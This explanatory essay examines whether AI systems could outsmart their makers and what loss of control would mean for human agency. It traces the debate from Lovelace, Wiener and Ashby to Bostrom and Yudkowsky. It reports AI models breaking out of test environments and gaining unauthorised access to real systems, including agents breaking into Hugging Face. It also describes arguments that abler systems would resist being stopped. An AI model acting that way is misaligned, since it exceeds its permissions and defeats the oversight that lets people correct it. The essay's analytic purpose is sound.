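# Whether Humans Can Be Outsmarted by the Systems They Build, and What That Means for Human Agency

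## What it means to be outsmarted and to keep agency

People were asking whether they could build a machine that exceeds them, and what would then become of them, before computers existed. Samuel Butler raised the question in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), and a footnote in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that the mathematician Alan Turing cited the novel when he wrote about machines taking control. Research on artificial intelligence (AI) has since made it a question about particular systems that a few companies train and sell. People disagree about how capable these systems are, and about whether a more capable machine would defeat its makers (the people and organisations that design or train it), serve them, or take over so much of their work that they no longer decide much.

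On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon brought this question to a large public when he resigned from Anthropic and explained why on the social platform X. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He was referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of it. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend and to act on acceptable values, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the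 chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*.

The idea of a machine that can outsmart people goes back decades. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who specialises in AI, said that what's new "is the fact that we're getting so close to being outsmarted." In the same article, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, judged today's systems to be "nowhere near matching or exceeding the general capabilities of humans". The two may disagree less than it seems, because one can lose a contest to an opponent with large gaps in its abilities. People could therefore be close to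 being outsmarted, as Tegmark says, by systems that still fall far short of humans in general ability, as Mitchell says.

Coxon's own warning is loose in the same way. He expected "superhuman systems" that could "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". Hacking is a skill at one kind of task, while revolutionizing any field would take very broad ability. Acquiring power is different from both, so a reader could believe the claim about hacking and doubt the rest.

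### Four claims

To surpass people at a task is to do it better than they do, with no conflict implied. A pocket calculator surpasses everyone at long division. To outsmart someone is to get one's way against them, where aims conflict, by better prediction, planning or deception. A swindler may outsmart a victim who is the abler person in every other respect. Statements about AI slide between the two words, and behind the slide stand four separate claims:

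1. AI systems surpass people at some task.
2. AI systems surpass people at nearly all intellectual work.
3. AI systems would win where their aims and people's aims conflict.
4. People would lose their say over the future.

An "aim" in this sense does not require an inner life. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI system as setting goals once its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, without reference to consciousness.

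Chess engines show that being surpassed, being outsmarted and losing agency are different things. No grandmaster now has a realistic chance against a good engine on an ordinary laptop, but the same engine cannot draft a letter or plan a journey. In a way it does outsmart its opponent, since the two sides have opposed aims and the engine looks further ahead. But they are opposed only within the game. A losing player can close the laptop, and the engine's calculations don't represent the laptop, the player or the power switch. People still decide how chess is played, even though they no longer play it best. Federations write the rules and forbid engine help in tournaments, and players use engines to train.

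It is fair to object that the example is too easy, because a chess engine deals only with sixty-four squares. For the other claims to be plausible, a system would need to deal with the world outside its task, including people, and pursue aims that people could obstruct by intervening.

The other claims can also be true independently of one another. The claim that AI systems would win a conflict could be true even if no serious conflict ever arose. AI systems also wouldn't need to be good at everything to win, since skill at breaking into computers and persuading people might be enough in a given case. People could also lose some of their say without any contest. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control through disruption, without any AI system gaining it, and give the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. Such a court has less control over its own judgments.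 This is a modest loss compared with humanity losing its say over its future, and Chin and colleagues allow for the difference by describing control as existing at several levels, where losing it at a low level need not mean losing it higher up.

If claim 2 came true by a wide margin, the result would be superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Published definitions set different thresholds. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good defined his "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any one man, however clever. A petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, defines it as a system that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Tegmark's illustration for CBS News was an AI, or a mass of them, smarter than all eight billion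 people together. The gap between Good's machine and Tegmark's is large, because a system could outdo every individual scientist and still fall short of the world's scientists working together, with their laboratories and division of labour.

Prominent statements about AI often move from superior ability to loss of human control without explaining the link. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that AI would probably end up "vastly outperforming the best humans" in nearly every field. He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over a superintelligence a thousand times smarter, as TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reported. The passages in that report do not explain why a more capable system would resist correction, or why people would give up correcting it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist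 at Berkeley, prefers to ask how people could "retain power forever over entities more powerful than human beings", a question he repeated in NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*. His wording assumes that the machines are already more powerful, which settles who has control. It remains open whether being better at intellectual work would make them more powerful.

### Agency, for a person and for a society

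Philosophers use "agency" to mean the exercise of a capacity to act. The standard conception, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes it, ties action to intention, but critics reply that some beings act without forming intentions. The worry about AI requires a more demanding notion of agency than either view. A person has agency in this sense when she can form aims, choose between real options, and have her choice make a difference.

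Chin and colleagues define control in nearly the same terms: whoever is in control can choose goals that are within reach but not "a foregone conclusion", and can count on attaining them. Travelling faster than light is not within reach, and a lottery winner has reached a goal but could not have counted on it. Humanity does not control the sunrise, even though people want the sun to come up and it always does, because it would come up whatever they did. Similarly, people living in comfort under the management of machines might get everything they wanted and still have no agency, if they would have got the same things whatever they had chosen.

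Someone can also have formal authority over an outcome without having agency over it. Every act of the British Parliament needs the monarch's assent to become law, but no monarch has withheld it since Queen Anne in 1708, and by convention none may. The monarch takes the last step in making every statute, yet the statutes would be the same whoever was monarch. Whether someone has agency over an outcome depends on whether a different choice would change it.

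A society has agency when its members can settle on common aims, have more than one course open to them, and can change course by deciding to. It does not need a single leader. Chin and colleagues give the example of Nicolas Bourbaki, the shared name of a group of mathematicians, formed in France in the 1930s, who set out to put modern mathematics on a rigorous and abstract footing and criticised one another's drafts. On their account, a group needs a way of sensing what is happening, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in its way, and members whose own goals fit the common one well enough.

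A society can keep its agency when one of its members loses some. When the monarch's veto fell out of use, Parliament gained the power the crown lost, and the country could still decide its laws. A group can also become unable to change direction even though everyone in it still makes choices. Tegmark argues that AI companies are in this position, in a *Corriere della Sera* interview relayed by Newsbomb's *«Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη είναι ήδη εκτός ελέγχου»*. Their leaders know the dangers, he says, but none can stop because none trusts the others.

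Anyone who asserts or denies claim 4, that people would lose their say, ought to specify which people they mean. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warned in September that even if alignment succeeded, superintelligences would obey "a tiny handful of people". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denies that superintelligence is coming and locates the danger in the people who own the technology. In either case, humanity keeps its say only in the sense that some humans have it, while nearly everyone alive loses theirs.

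### Loss of control

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or redirect AI systems that affect them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), similarly describes humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Other definitions are stricter or looser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) limits the term to cases where systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) requires only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) counts even a chatbot getting round one of its guardrails as technically a loss-of-control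 event. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compared published definitions and found no common one.

So whether people are already losing control can depend on the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found early signs of the relevant capabilities in current systems, though not at levels that would enable loss of control in the strict sense. Tegmark told CBS News that in an unfettered race to build superintelligent robots, the probability of losing control within the next few decades would be "way above 50%", but he told *Corriere della Sera* that the loss had already happened. These statements are compatible because the first is about control over future machines and the second is about control over the race to build them.

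*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* uses an existing distinction between passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to AI systems out of trust or competitive pressure, and active loss of control, in which the systems circumvent or oppose oversight. Oversight means people judging an AI system's work and conduct, with or without tools, and correcting it. Only active loss depends on claim 3. Both kinds can lead to disempowerment, a decline in people's influence over outcomes through defeat or gradual reliance.

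But losing control of a system is not the same as losing control of the future. If a program runs on stolen servers and nobody can delete it, it is out of control, but human life may still go on. Chin and colleagues observe that writers often imply that one loss leads to the other, and that it is not always clear how, concretely, this would happen. Coxon and Hubinger fear a further outcome, extinction. In InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026), Tegmark separates the question of whether AI would destroy people from whether they would remain masters of the Earth. He compares people's prospects with those of horses, which humans keep because they find them useful or like them, and which have no say in the arrangement.

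### Why makers can be surprised by what they make

The summer before Coxon resigned, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. This is odd to anyone used to ordinary software. A payroll program does what its programmers wrote, and if it pays the wrong people, somebody can look for the faulty line.

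Engineers write much less of a present-day AI system. They write a program that sets up a network of adjustable numbers, often many billions of them, and a procedure for adjusting them. Coxon worked on the first stage of training, pre-training, in which models absorb immense quantities of data, as Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) explains. Roughly, a language model's network receives a stretch of text and guesses what comes next. The procedure then measures the error and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After a huge number of repetitions, the network predicts text well and has also gained abilities, such as translation or programming, that nobody wrote into it. In later stages, the engineers give it questions and tasks, score the results, and shift the numbers towards whatever earned high scores.

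The makers therefore choose the data, the scoring and the procedure, but training sets the numbers that produce the system's behavior. Nobody can yet confidently predict from those numbers what the system will do in a new situation. The system may also have earned high scores through methods the makers never thought of and would not have approved. Nolan reported that Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic on overseeing models, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". It is not clear that the problem is getting easier. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in September that the "thought" processes of advanced models are becoming harder to examine, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem". Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*.

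Systems that surprise their makers are not new. The programmers of an old-fashioned chess engine wrote every line of it, yet they could not predict its moves either, or they would have played as well as it did. They did know what the moves were for, because they had written the goal themselves. The makers of a trained system may also be wrong about its goal, which makes the surprise more serious.

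Ordinary bugs surprise people all the time, so a machine that surprises its maker has not necessarily outsmarted him. The incidents of that summer come closer to outsmarting than a bug does. Marks described the test environments as secure and said the models had hacked their way out "even though no one asked them to do this". If so, the systems got past barriers that people had put up to prevent exactly that. Both companies then paused some of their evaluations and added monitoring and guardrails. They could still intervene, which counts against calling the episodes a loss of control in the strict sense.

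### Where the main views stand

People who hold that a machine cannot exceed its maker deny that AI systems could surpass people at nearly all intellectual work, and so reject the fears that depend on this, though few would now dispute that machines can surpass people at single tasks such as chess. Mitchell's remark is about today's systems, so it does not commit her to this view. Those who expect abler systems to outsmart people and take control accept all four claims and treat each as a step towards the next. Others accept the claims about ability but think people can stay in charge, either because conflict is avoidable or because the abler side need not win it. Wang partly agrees with this group, since he believes that AI could leave everyone with more agency, but he doubts that the industry's present path leads there. Those who think people will give control away accept that systems surpass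 people at many tasks and that people would lose their say, but their view requires neither superintelligence nor a conflict. Those who find being surpassed important in itself, as a reason for shame, awe or pride, need only the claims about ability and can leave the other two open.

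## The view that a machine cannot exceed its maker

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She thought such an engine might one day compose music, but she warned readers not to expect too much of it, because it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could only do what people knew how to order it to do. If she was right, whatever a machine achieves originates with the person who instructed it.

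The view has an older root in metaphysics. In his *Meditations* (1641), Descartes argued for God's existence from the principle that there must be at least as much reality in the total cause of a thing as in the thing itself. *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter in the collected papers of the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, edited by Roger Conant, says that the argument from design rests on a related principle, that nothing can show more design than its designer put into it. Applied to machines, this means that a skilful machine needs a maker at least as skilful. A spark that burns down a forest seems to be a counterexample. A defender can answer that the spark only released energy already stored in the trees, but this saves the principle only by counting the trees as part of the cause.

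Lovelace denied that a machine could come up with anything new. Nobody who held this view disputed that a machine could calculate faster than its maker, using steps the maker already knew.

Alan Turing replied to Ada Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He answered the objection that a machine never does anything really new by pointing out that a person's original work may also develop from what they were taught. He answered the objection that a machine can never surprise us by saying that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He thought this second objection rested on the mistaken assumption, especially common among philosophers and mathematicians, that whoever knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Someone can learn Euclid's axioms in an afternoon and spend a lifetime on the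 theorems, just as programmers can write a chess engine and be unable to predict its moves.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), thought the public drew a dangerous conclusion from Lovelace's idea. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he observed that people who believe nothing comes out of a machine except what someone put into it often conclude that they can interfere with the machine whenever they like, and he rejected both beliefs.

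Against the belief that machines cannot be original, Wiener pointed to programs that learned to play draughts (checkers). The programmer gives such a program a list of factors, such as the number of pieces and their mobility, and the program analyzes past games to find which weighting of the factors goes with winning. After 10 to 20 hours, the programs could beat their programmers. In his later book *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener considered the objection that the designer had built all this intelligence in. He agreed that this was true in one sense, but argued that a designer who had foreseen all of the machine's new habits would have had no trouble beating it.

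Wiener argued that people cannot always step in, because they may be too slow. He allowed that they may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But if they need longer to understand what it is doing than it needs to do it, their criticism comes too late to matter. He said this can happen even when the machine is no cleverer than its owner. To stop a machine, a person needs both a way to stop it and the knowledge that it is time to do so, and people can learn that only at human speed. Wiener compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because he cannot sense the position of his body. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

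Designers can partly compensate for a machine's speed by building an automatic safeguard that works just as fast. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed within minutes, an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in one heavily sold futures contract for five seconds, and its price began to recover. No person could have reacted so fast. But someone had to decide beforehand what should trigger the pause, which is hard to do for dangers nobody has thought of.

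Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the best-known draughts program, disagreed with Wiener completely. He replied in *Science* four months later, in a piece excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. He thought anyone who disagreed must believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion.

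Samuel told Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, that his program beat him through memory, accuracy and speed, doing in seconds a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. He also argued that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes a higher order of understanding than having the intelligence it imitates. He thought machines might one day rewrite their own rules and design more powerful machines, but only after people understood how to show them, and so people would stay on top.

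The two men were partly arguing about different things. Samuel denied that machines have a will, but Wiener's dangers didn't depend on one. The genies and talismans in Wiener's article are dangerous because they grant wishes literally, and the bottle factory ruins its owner by doing exactly what he asked. Samuel could still blame whoever gave the instruction, and two decades later he did. Commenting on one of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) accused those who followed Wiener of "flaying the computer for man's failings". He granted that computers had become far more complex than Wiener had expected in 1952, but still judged the fears largely unjustified.

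Samuel's claim about understanding is weaker, because his own program is evidence against it. He needed to understand how a program could improve, but he did not need to understand draughts better than the program came to play it. He also described a machine's intentions as ones the programmer specified in advance, which fits present-day AI systems poorly because their behaviour comes out of training.

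### How a designer can build in more than he knows

Ashby, an English psychiatrist, took up the question in *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* (1952), eight years before the exchange between Wiener and Samuel. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had already written in Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) that a chess machine might well defeat the designer of its program. But Shannon's machine would win because it calculated faster. Given weeks for each move, the designer could do the same calculation and take it deeper, so Lovelace could have accepted a victory of that kind.

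Ashby therefore limited the machine to looking no further ahead than its designer can, so it can win only through a better strategy than the one he gave it. That makes the problem much harder. A programmer who lists all the good moves gets a machine no better than himself, as Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* points out, and the same holds if he lists the good strategies.

In Ashby's solution, the designer connects the machine to a source of random variation that keeps altering its strategy. Most of the alterations make its play worse, but a few improve it in ways he would not have thought of. He also has the machine keep the alterations that lead to wins and discard the others, so he only needs to be able to tell when a game is won, not whether a strategy is good.

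In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), Ashby extended this into an account of intelligence as selection. A child doodling at random could write down a correct trigonometric equation, but he is not a mathematician, because he would just as readily write down a false one. On this account, new ideas are easy to produce, and genius consists of rejecting most of them.

He then addressed the objection that a device can select only what its designer made it to select. He replied that medieval engineers must often have said that no machine worked by a man could give out more work than the man put in. Yet a stoker shovelling coal keeps a whole factory running without breaking the law of conservation of energy, because his small effort releases a much larger supply of power. A designer can amplify selection in the same way. If a man knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to telephone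 Green, he has chosen one of two, which is one bit of selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is 15.6 bits, because picking one item out of 50,000 takes between fifteen and sixteen yes-or-no questions.

Few people would conclude that the secretary is fifteen times as intelligent as her employer, since she only looks up a name in a book where somebody else has printed the answer. Ashby's measure covers how far a choice narrows the possibilities, but not how hard it was to narrow them. The telephone call therefore shows that selection can be amplified, but a sceptic can still ask whether a machine could find anything difficult this way in a reasonable time.

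A small example shows how a machine could exceed its maker. Suppose a draughts program judges positions by twenty yes-or-no settings, such as whether to treat a piece on the edge of the board as strong or weak. Its designer, an average player, gets twelve right and eight wrong, and he can't tell which are which. The program reverses one setting at random, plays a match against the previous version, and keeps the change only if the new version wins.

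With eight of the twenty settings wrong, it takes 20/8, or 2.5, tries on average to hit a wrong one and correct it. With seven wrong it takes 20/7, about 2.9, and the last wrong setting takes 20. Altogether the program needs

20 × (1/8 + 1/7 + 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 54 tries

to get all twenty right. If it reshuffled every setting each time and kept nothing, it would need about a million tries, since there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. After about 54 matches, then, the program judges positions better than its designer does, while looking no further ahead.

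The example makes the task easier by assuming that a match reliably reveals the better version and that each setting helps or harms regardless of the others. If the settings depend on one another, the program can get stuck at a point where any single change makes it worse, even though two changes together would make it better. Ashby illustrated how much this matters with an imagined problem of a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values. If a machine can test the components separately, it needs at most 100,000 tests, which take a little over a day at one per second. If it has to test whole combinations, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ to test, and no conceivable increase in speed would help. He expected most real problems to fall somewhere between these cases. He thought chess was unusually awkward because moving a rook one square can abruptly change the value of a position.

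He also accepted, in *What is an intelligent machine?*, that neither a person nor a computer can select better than chance without receiving and processing information. So the machine in his chess paper gets some of its skill from its designer and some from the results of its games. Conant, summarizing the paper, concludes that the true designer of such a machine is the person together with the environment. Descartes could have agreed, since he spoke of the total cause. The old principle may be sound, but it compares the machine with everything that shaped it, and the human maker is only one part of that.

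### Two programs that outplayed their makers

Samuel's program was the first well-known case. In his 1959 report, he describes having it play against a copy of itself. One copy adjusted its weights during play while the other kept its weights fixed, and when the first won, the second copied its weights. If the first kept losing, the program made a drastic change, such as setting that copy's most important weight to zero. Samuel supplied the rules, a sense of direction and a list of 38 features that might matter, of which the program used 16 at a time. He did not specify how much each feature mattered or whether it was good or bad to have. He reported that after eight to ten hours of play the program could beat him.

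This was a modest achievement, because Samuel was no expert. Wiener reported that Samuel could win again after some further instruction and practice, although according to Burck the program was beating him consistently in 1964. It was still far behind the best players in 1966, when it lost all eight games against the two players then contesting the world championship.

The sceptics of the 1960s judged the pace of progress better than the enthusiasts did. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, and Burck found that he still stood by the forecast in 1964. It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue won by examining up to 200 million positions a second, the kind of victory Ashby had set aside.

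AlphaZero comes closer to what Ashby had in mind. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the system in full in 2018. Its makers gave it the rules of chess but no human games to learn from. Its network took in a position and produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. A search procedure used these to explore promising lines of play, and usually found a better move than the network alone would have chosen. After each game, training moved the network's probabilities towards the search's choices and its estimate towards the actual result, and the improved network then made later searches better.

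AlphaZero began by playing at random. After nine hours and 44 million games against itself, it played a thousand games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It won despite examining far fewer positions, about 60,000 a second to Stockfish's 60 million.

It still looked at far more positions than a person can. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind had trained by similar means, provides a closer test of Ashby's handicap. Its network was rated at about 3,050 without searching ahead at all, not far below the 3,140 of the earlier program that had beaten the European champion.

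AlphaZero could learn so much from playing itself, with nothing from outside except the rules, because the rules of chess already determine which moves win. Its makers knew the rules but not everything that followed from them, a gap Turing had pointed out in 1950.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), tried to show that there is one thing a person can do and a machine cannot. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving statements from them. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. The argument runs as follows:

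1. Suppose that a machine's reasoning amounts to a formal system F, and that F can prove every mathematical truth that a certain person can establish.
2. Gödel showed that if F is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, there is a statement G that F cannot prove. Roughly, G means "F does not prove this statement".
3. The person can see that G is true, since F indeed does not prove it.
4. So the person can establish a truth that F cannot prove, which contradicts the supposition.

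Most critics attack the third step, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam did in 1960. The person can prove only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To drop the "if", she has to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to match her own mathematical reasoning, so she would have to know that her own reasoning is consistent. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Claiming that she can know her own reasoning is consistent therefore assumes the advantage over machines that the argument was meant to prove.

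People have been wrong about whether their own reasoning is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that it contained a contradiction. Lucas replied that people correct the contradictions they find, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove anything. But a machine can also withdraw a statement that leads to a contradiction. Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that their methods are sound once they have corrected their slips. David Chalmers answered that anyone who believes they know they are sound is led into a contradiction by that belief alone, whether or not the mind is a machine.

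Gödel himself concluded, more cautiously, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems the mind can never solve. He hoped the first was true but did not think his theorem had proved it.

Even if the argument were sound, it would show only that, for any given machine, a person could prove certain statements that the machine could not. The machine might still play better chess, or prove theorems that no person had proved, as some recent systems have. Turing added in 1947 that such results apply to machines that are supposed never to make mistakes, and leave open how intelligent a fallible machine could be.

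### Minds as systems too complex to model

A more recent defence comes from Jobst Landgrebe, who works on AI in industry, and the philosopher Barry Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They start from the premise that a computer can only carry out calculations. Engineers would therefore need a mathematical model of whatever produces general intelligence in people to give a computer the same kind of intelligence. Mathematicians can model the planets well because the same few laws always govern their motion. A human being is, in Landgrebe and Smith's terms, a complex system that constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, changes its own parts, and responds differently according to context and history. They argue that no set of equations can predict such a system for long. Training on data doesn't help, in their view, because past behaviour is not a representative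 sample of what people will do next. They accept that machines beat people at games, where the rules are fixed.

Samuel made a rougher version of this argument. He told Burck that the chance of building a reasonable copy of the brain was about the same as the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck estimated that a copy would cost more than a quintillion dollars, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. Burck's own figures do not support this total. Ten billion cells with a hundred connections each would cost about 10 billion dollars, and even with 10,000 connections each they would cost only about a trillion.

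The weak point in both versions is the assumption that a machine must copy the mind to match what it does. AlphaZero plays chess better than any grandmaster without containing a model of a grandmaster's brain. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that, unlike conversation, chess is a closed world, and that a machine would have to model people to converse well. But people manage with approximate models of one another, and a machine would need only better approximations to surpass them. Similarly, nobody can predict the atmosphere exactly, yet computer models forecast the weather several days ahead better than any unaided person could.

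Recent evidence on conversation also counts against their book's claim that machines would not master human language. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, at the University of California, San Diego, had people hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time and then say which was the person. When the researchers instructed GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, to play a particular character, people picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. Five minutes is short, and a defender of the book's claim can ask for a longer test. But the argument doesn't specify how long the test would have to be, so it is hard to say what result would refute it.

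### What the view can still claim

If "exceed" means only that a system surpasses people at some task (claim 1), Samuel's program was already a counterexample by 1959. Defenders of the view can still argue that a machine's goals come from its maker. Samuel decided that his program should play draughts and what counted as winning, so in that sense it carried out his intentions even when it beat him.

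They can also point out that Ashby's method requires a test of success. Wiener made the same point with the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the balls are hedgehogs that keep unrolling and the Queen keeps changing the rules. Nobody can learn to win such a game, because winning has no meaning in it. Much of what people most want to do well, such as raising a child or governing a country, is more like that croquet game than draughts.

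People can invent a test for such work. Ashby suggested asking a machine for a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year. A machine might find one in which nobody would want to live. So a machine can surpass its maker at meeting a test and still fail to produce what the maker wanted. This is a reason to doubt claim 2, that AI systems surpass people at nearly all intellectual work, even if they beat people at board games.

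## The view that abler systems would outsmart us and take control

A machine that passes its maker's test without producing what the maker wanted does little harm as long as somebody can notice the fault and correct it. Many AI researchers fear that nobody will be able to do so once machines are abler than people. Their argument has taken many forms since 1951, and most of them fit these steps:

1. AI systems come to surpass people at nearly all intellectual work.
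2. The systems pursue aims that training did not fix exactly, and some of those aims conflict with what people want.
3. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to interfere, so the systems have reason to gather resources and to keep people from stopping them.
4. In a conflict, the abler side anticipates the weaker side's countermeasures.
5. So people lose control.

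*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the "extinction doctrine" because its supporters expect humanity to die out or lose power permanently. The paper contrasts it with the "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect equally fast progress but think whoever builds a superintelligence first will control it and use it to overpower everyone else. The two camps disagree mainly about whether the builders could control such a system.

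### From Turing to Yudkowsky and Soares

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) said that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He reasoned that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. These are reasons to expect very able machines, but he gave no reason to expect them to seek control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes his prediction in a timeline of such arguments.

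In another talk that year, quoted in Wilks's *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), Turing supposed that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments". People would have to know which moments were strategic, the difficulty Wiener raised nine years later.

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, explained how machines might become so much more capable than people. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed everyone at all such work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) begins by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In a passage that Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence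 Surpass Our Own?* quotes, he wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

That condition is hard to meet because people would need to control the machine before they could trust its advice on controlling it. A machine that was not docile might deliberately give them bad advice. Gradual progress would ease the problem, since people could ask a machine slightly abler than themselves to help them control the next one. In autobiographical notes from 1998, which James Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good suspected that the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction", because he thought international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover.

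Good did not explain why a machine might fail to be docile. The explanation most people now use comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defended two theses. One is the orthogonality thesis, which states that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could have a great deal of this skill and use it to count grains of sand or make as many paperclips as possible.

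Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would still pursue many of the same intermediate ones, a thesis he called instrumental convergence. An agent is more likely to reach a goal if it survives and keeps that goal, and more resources usually help too. Bostrom credited the underlying idea to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who had described such tendencies in 2008 as the "basic drives" of advanced AI.

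Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the argument to present-day training in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Earlier writers often imagined programmers writing down the wrong goal. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that engineers no longer write down the goal, and can only reward behaviour and hope that suitable aims result. They compare this with natural selection, which favoured people who passed on their genes but produced people who like sweet food and sex, and who now use artificial sweeteners and contraception. They add that the makers of a superintelligence would get only one attempt, because nobody would be left in a position to learn from a failure. They conclude that governments should jointly ban building one.

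### Warnings from OpenAI and Meta

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts much of this argument even though his company builds the systems it concerns. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he describes AI as "grown more than designed". Based on internal results that outsiders cannot check, he also strongly expects that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement.

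Pachocki's central concern is how a system will behave in situations unlike those in its training. Engineers can score a model's actions against written principles, but what the model learns may not carry over to cases the scoring never covered. He gives the example of the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026. They refrained from manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of their training. Engineers can also steer a model towards the well-behaved characters it has learned from human writing. Further training on very hard tasks can undo this, because the model may learn to redirect its well-meaning reasoning towards whatever achieves the goal.

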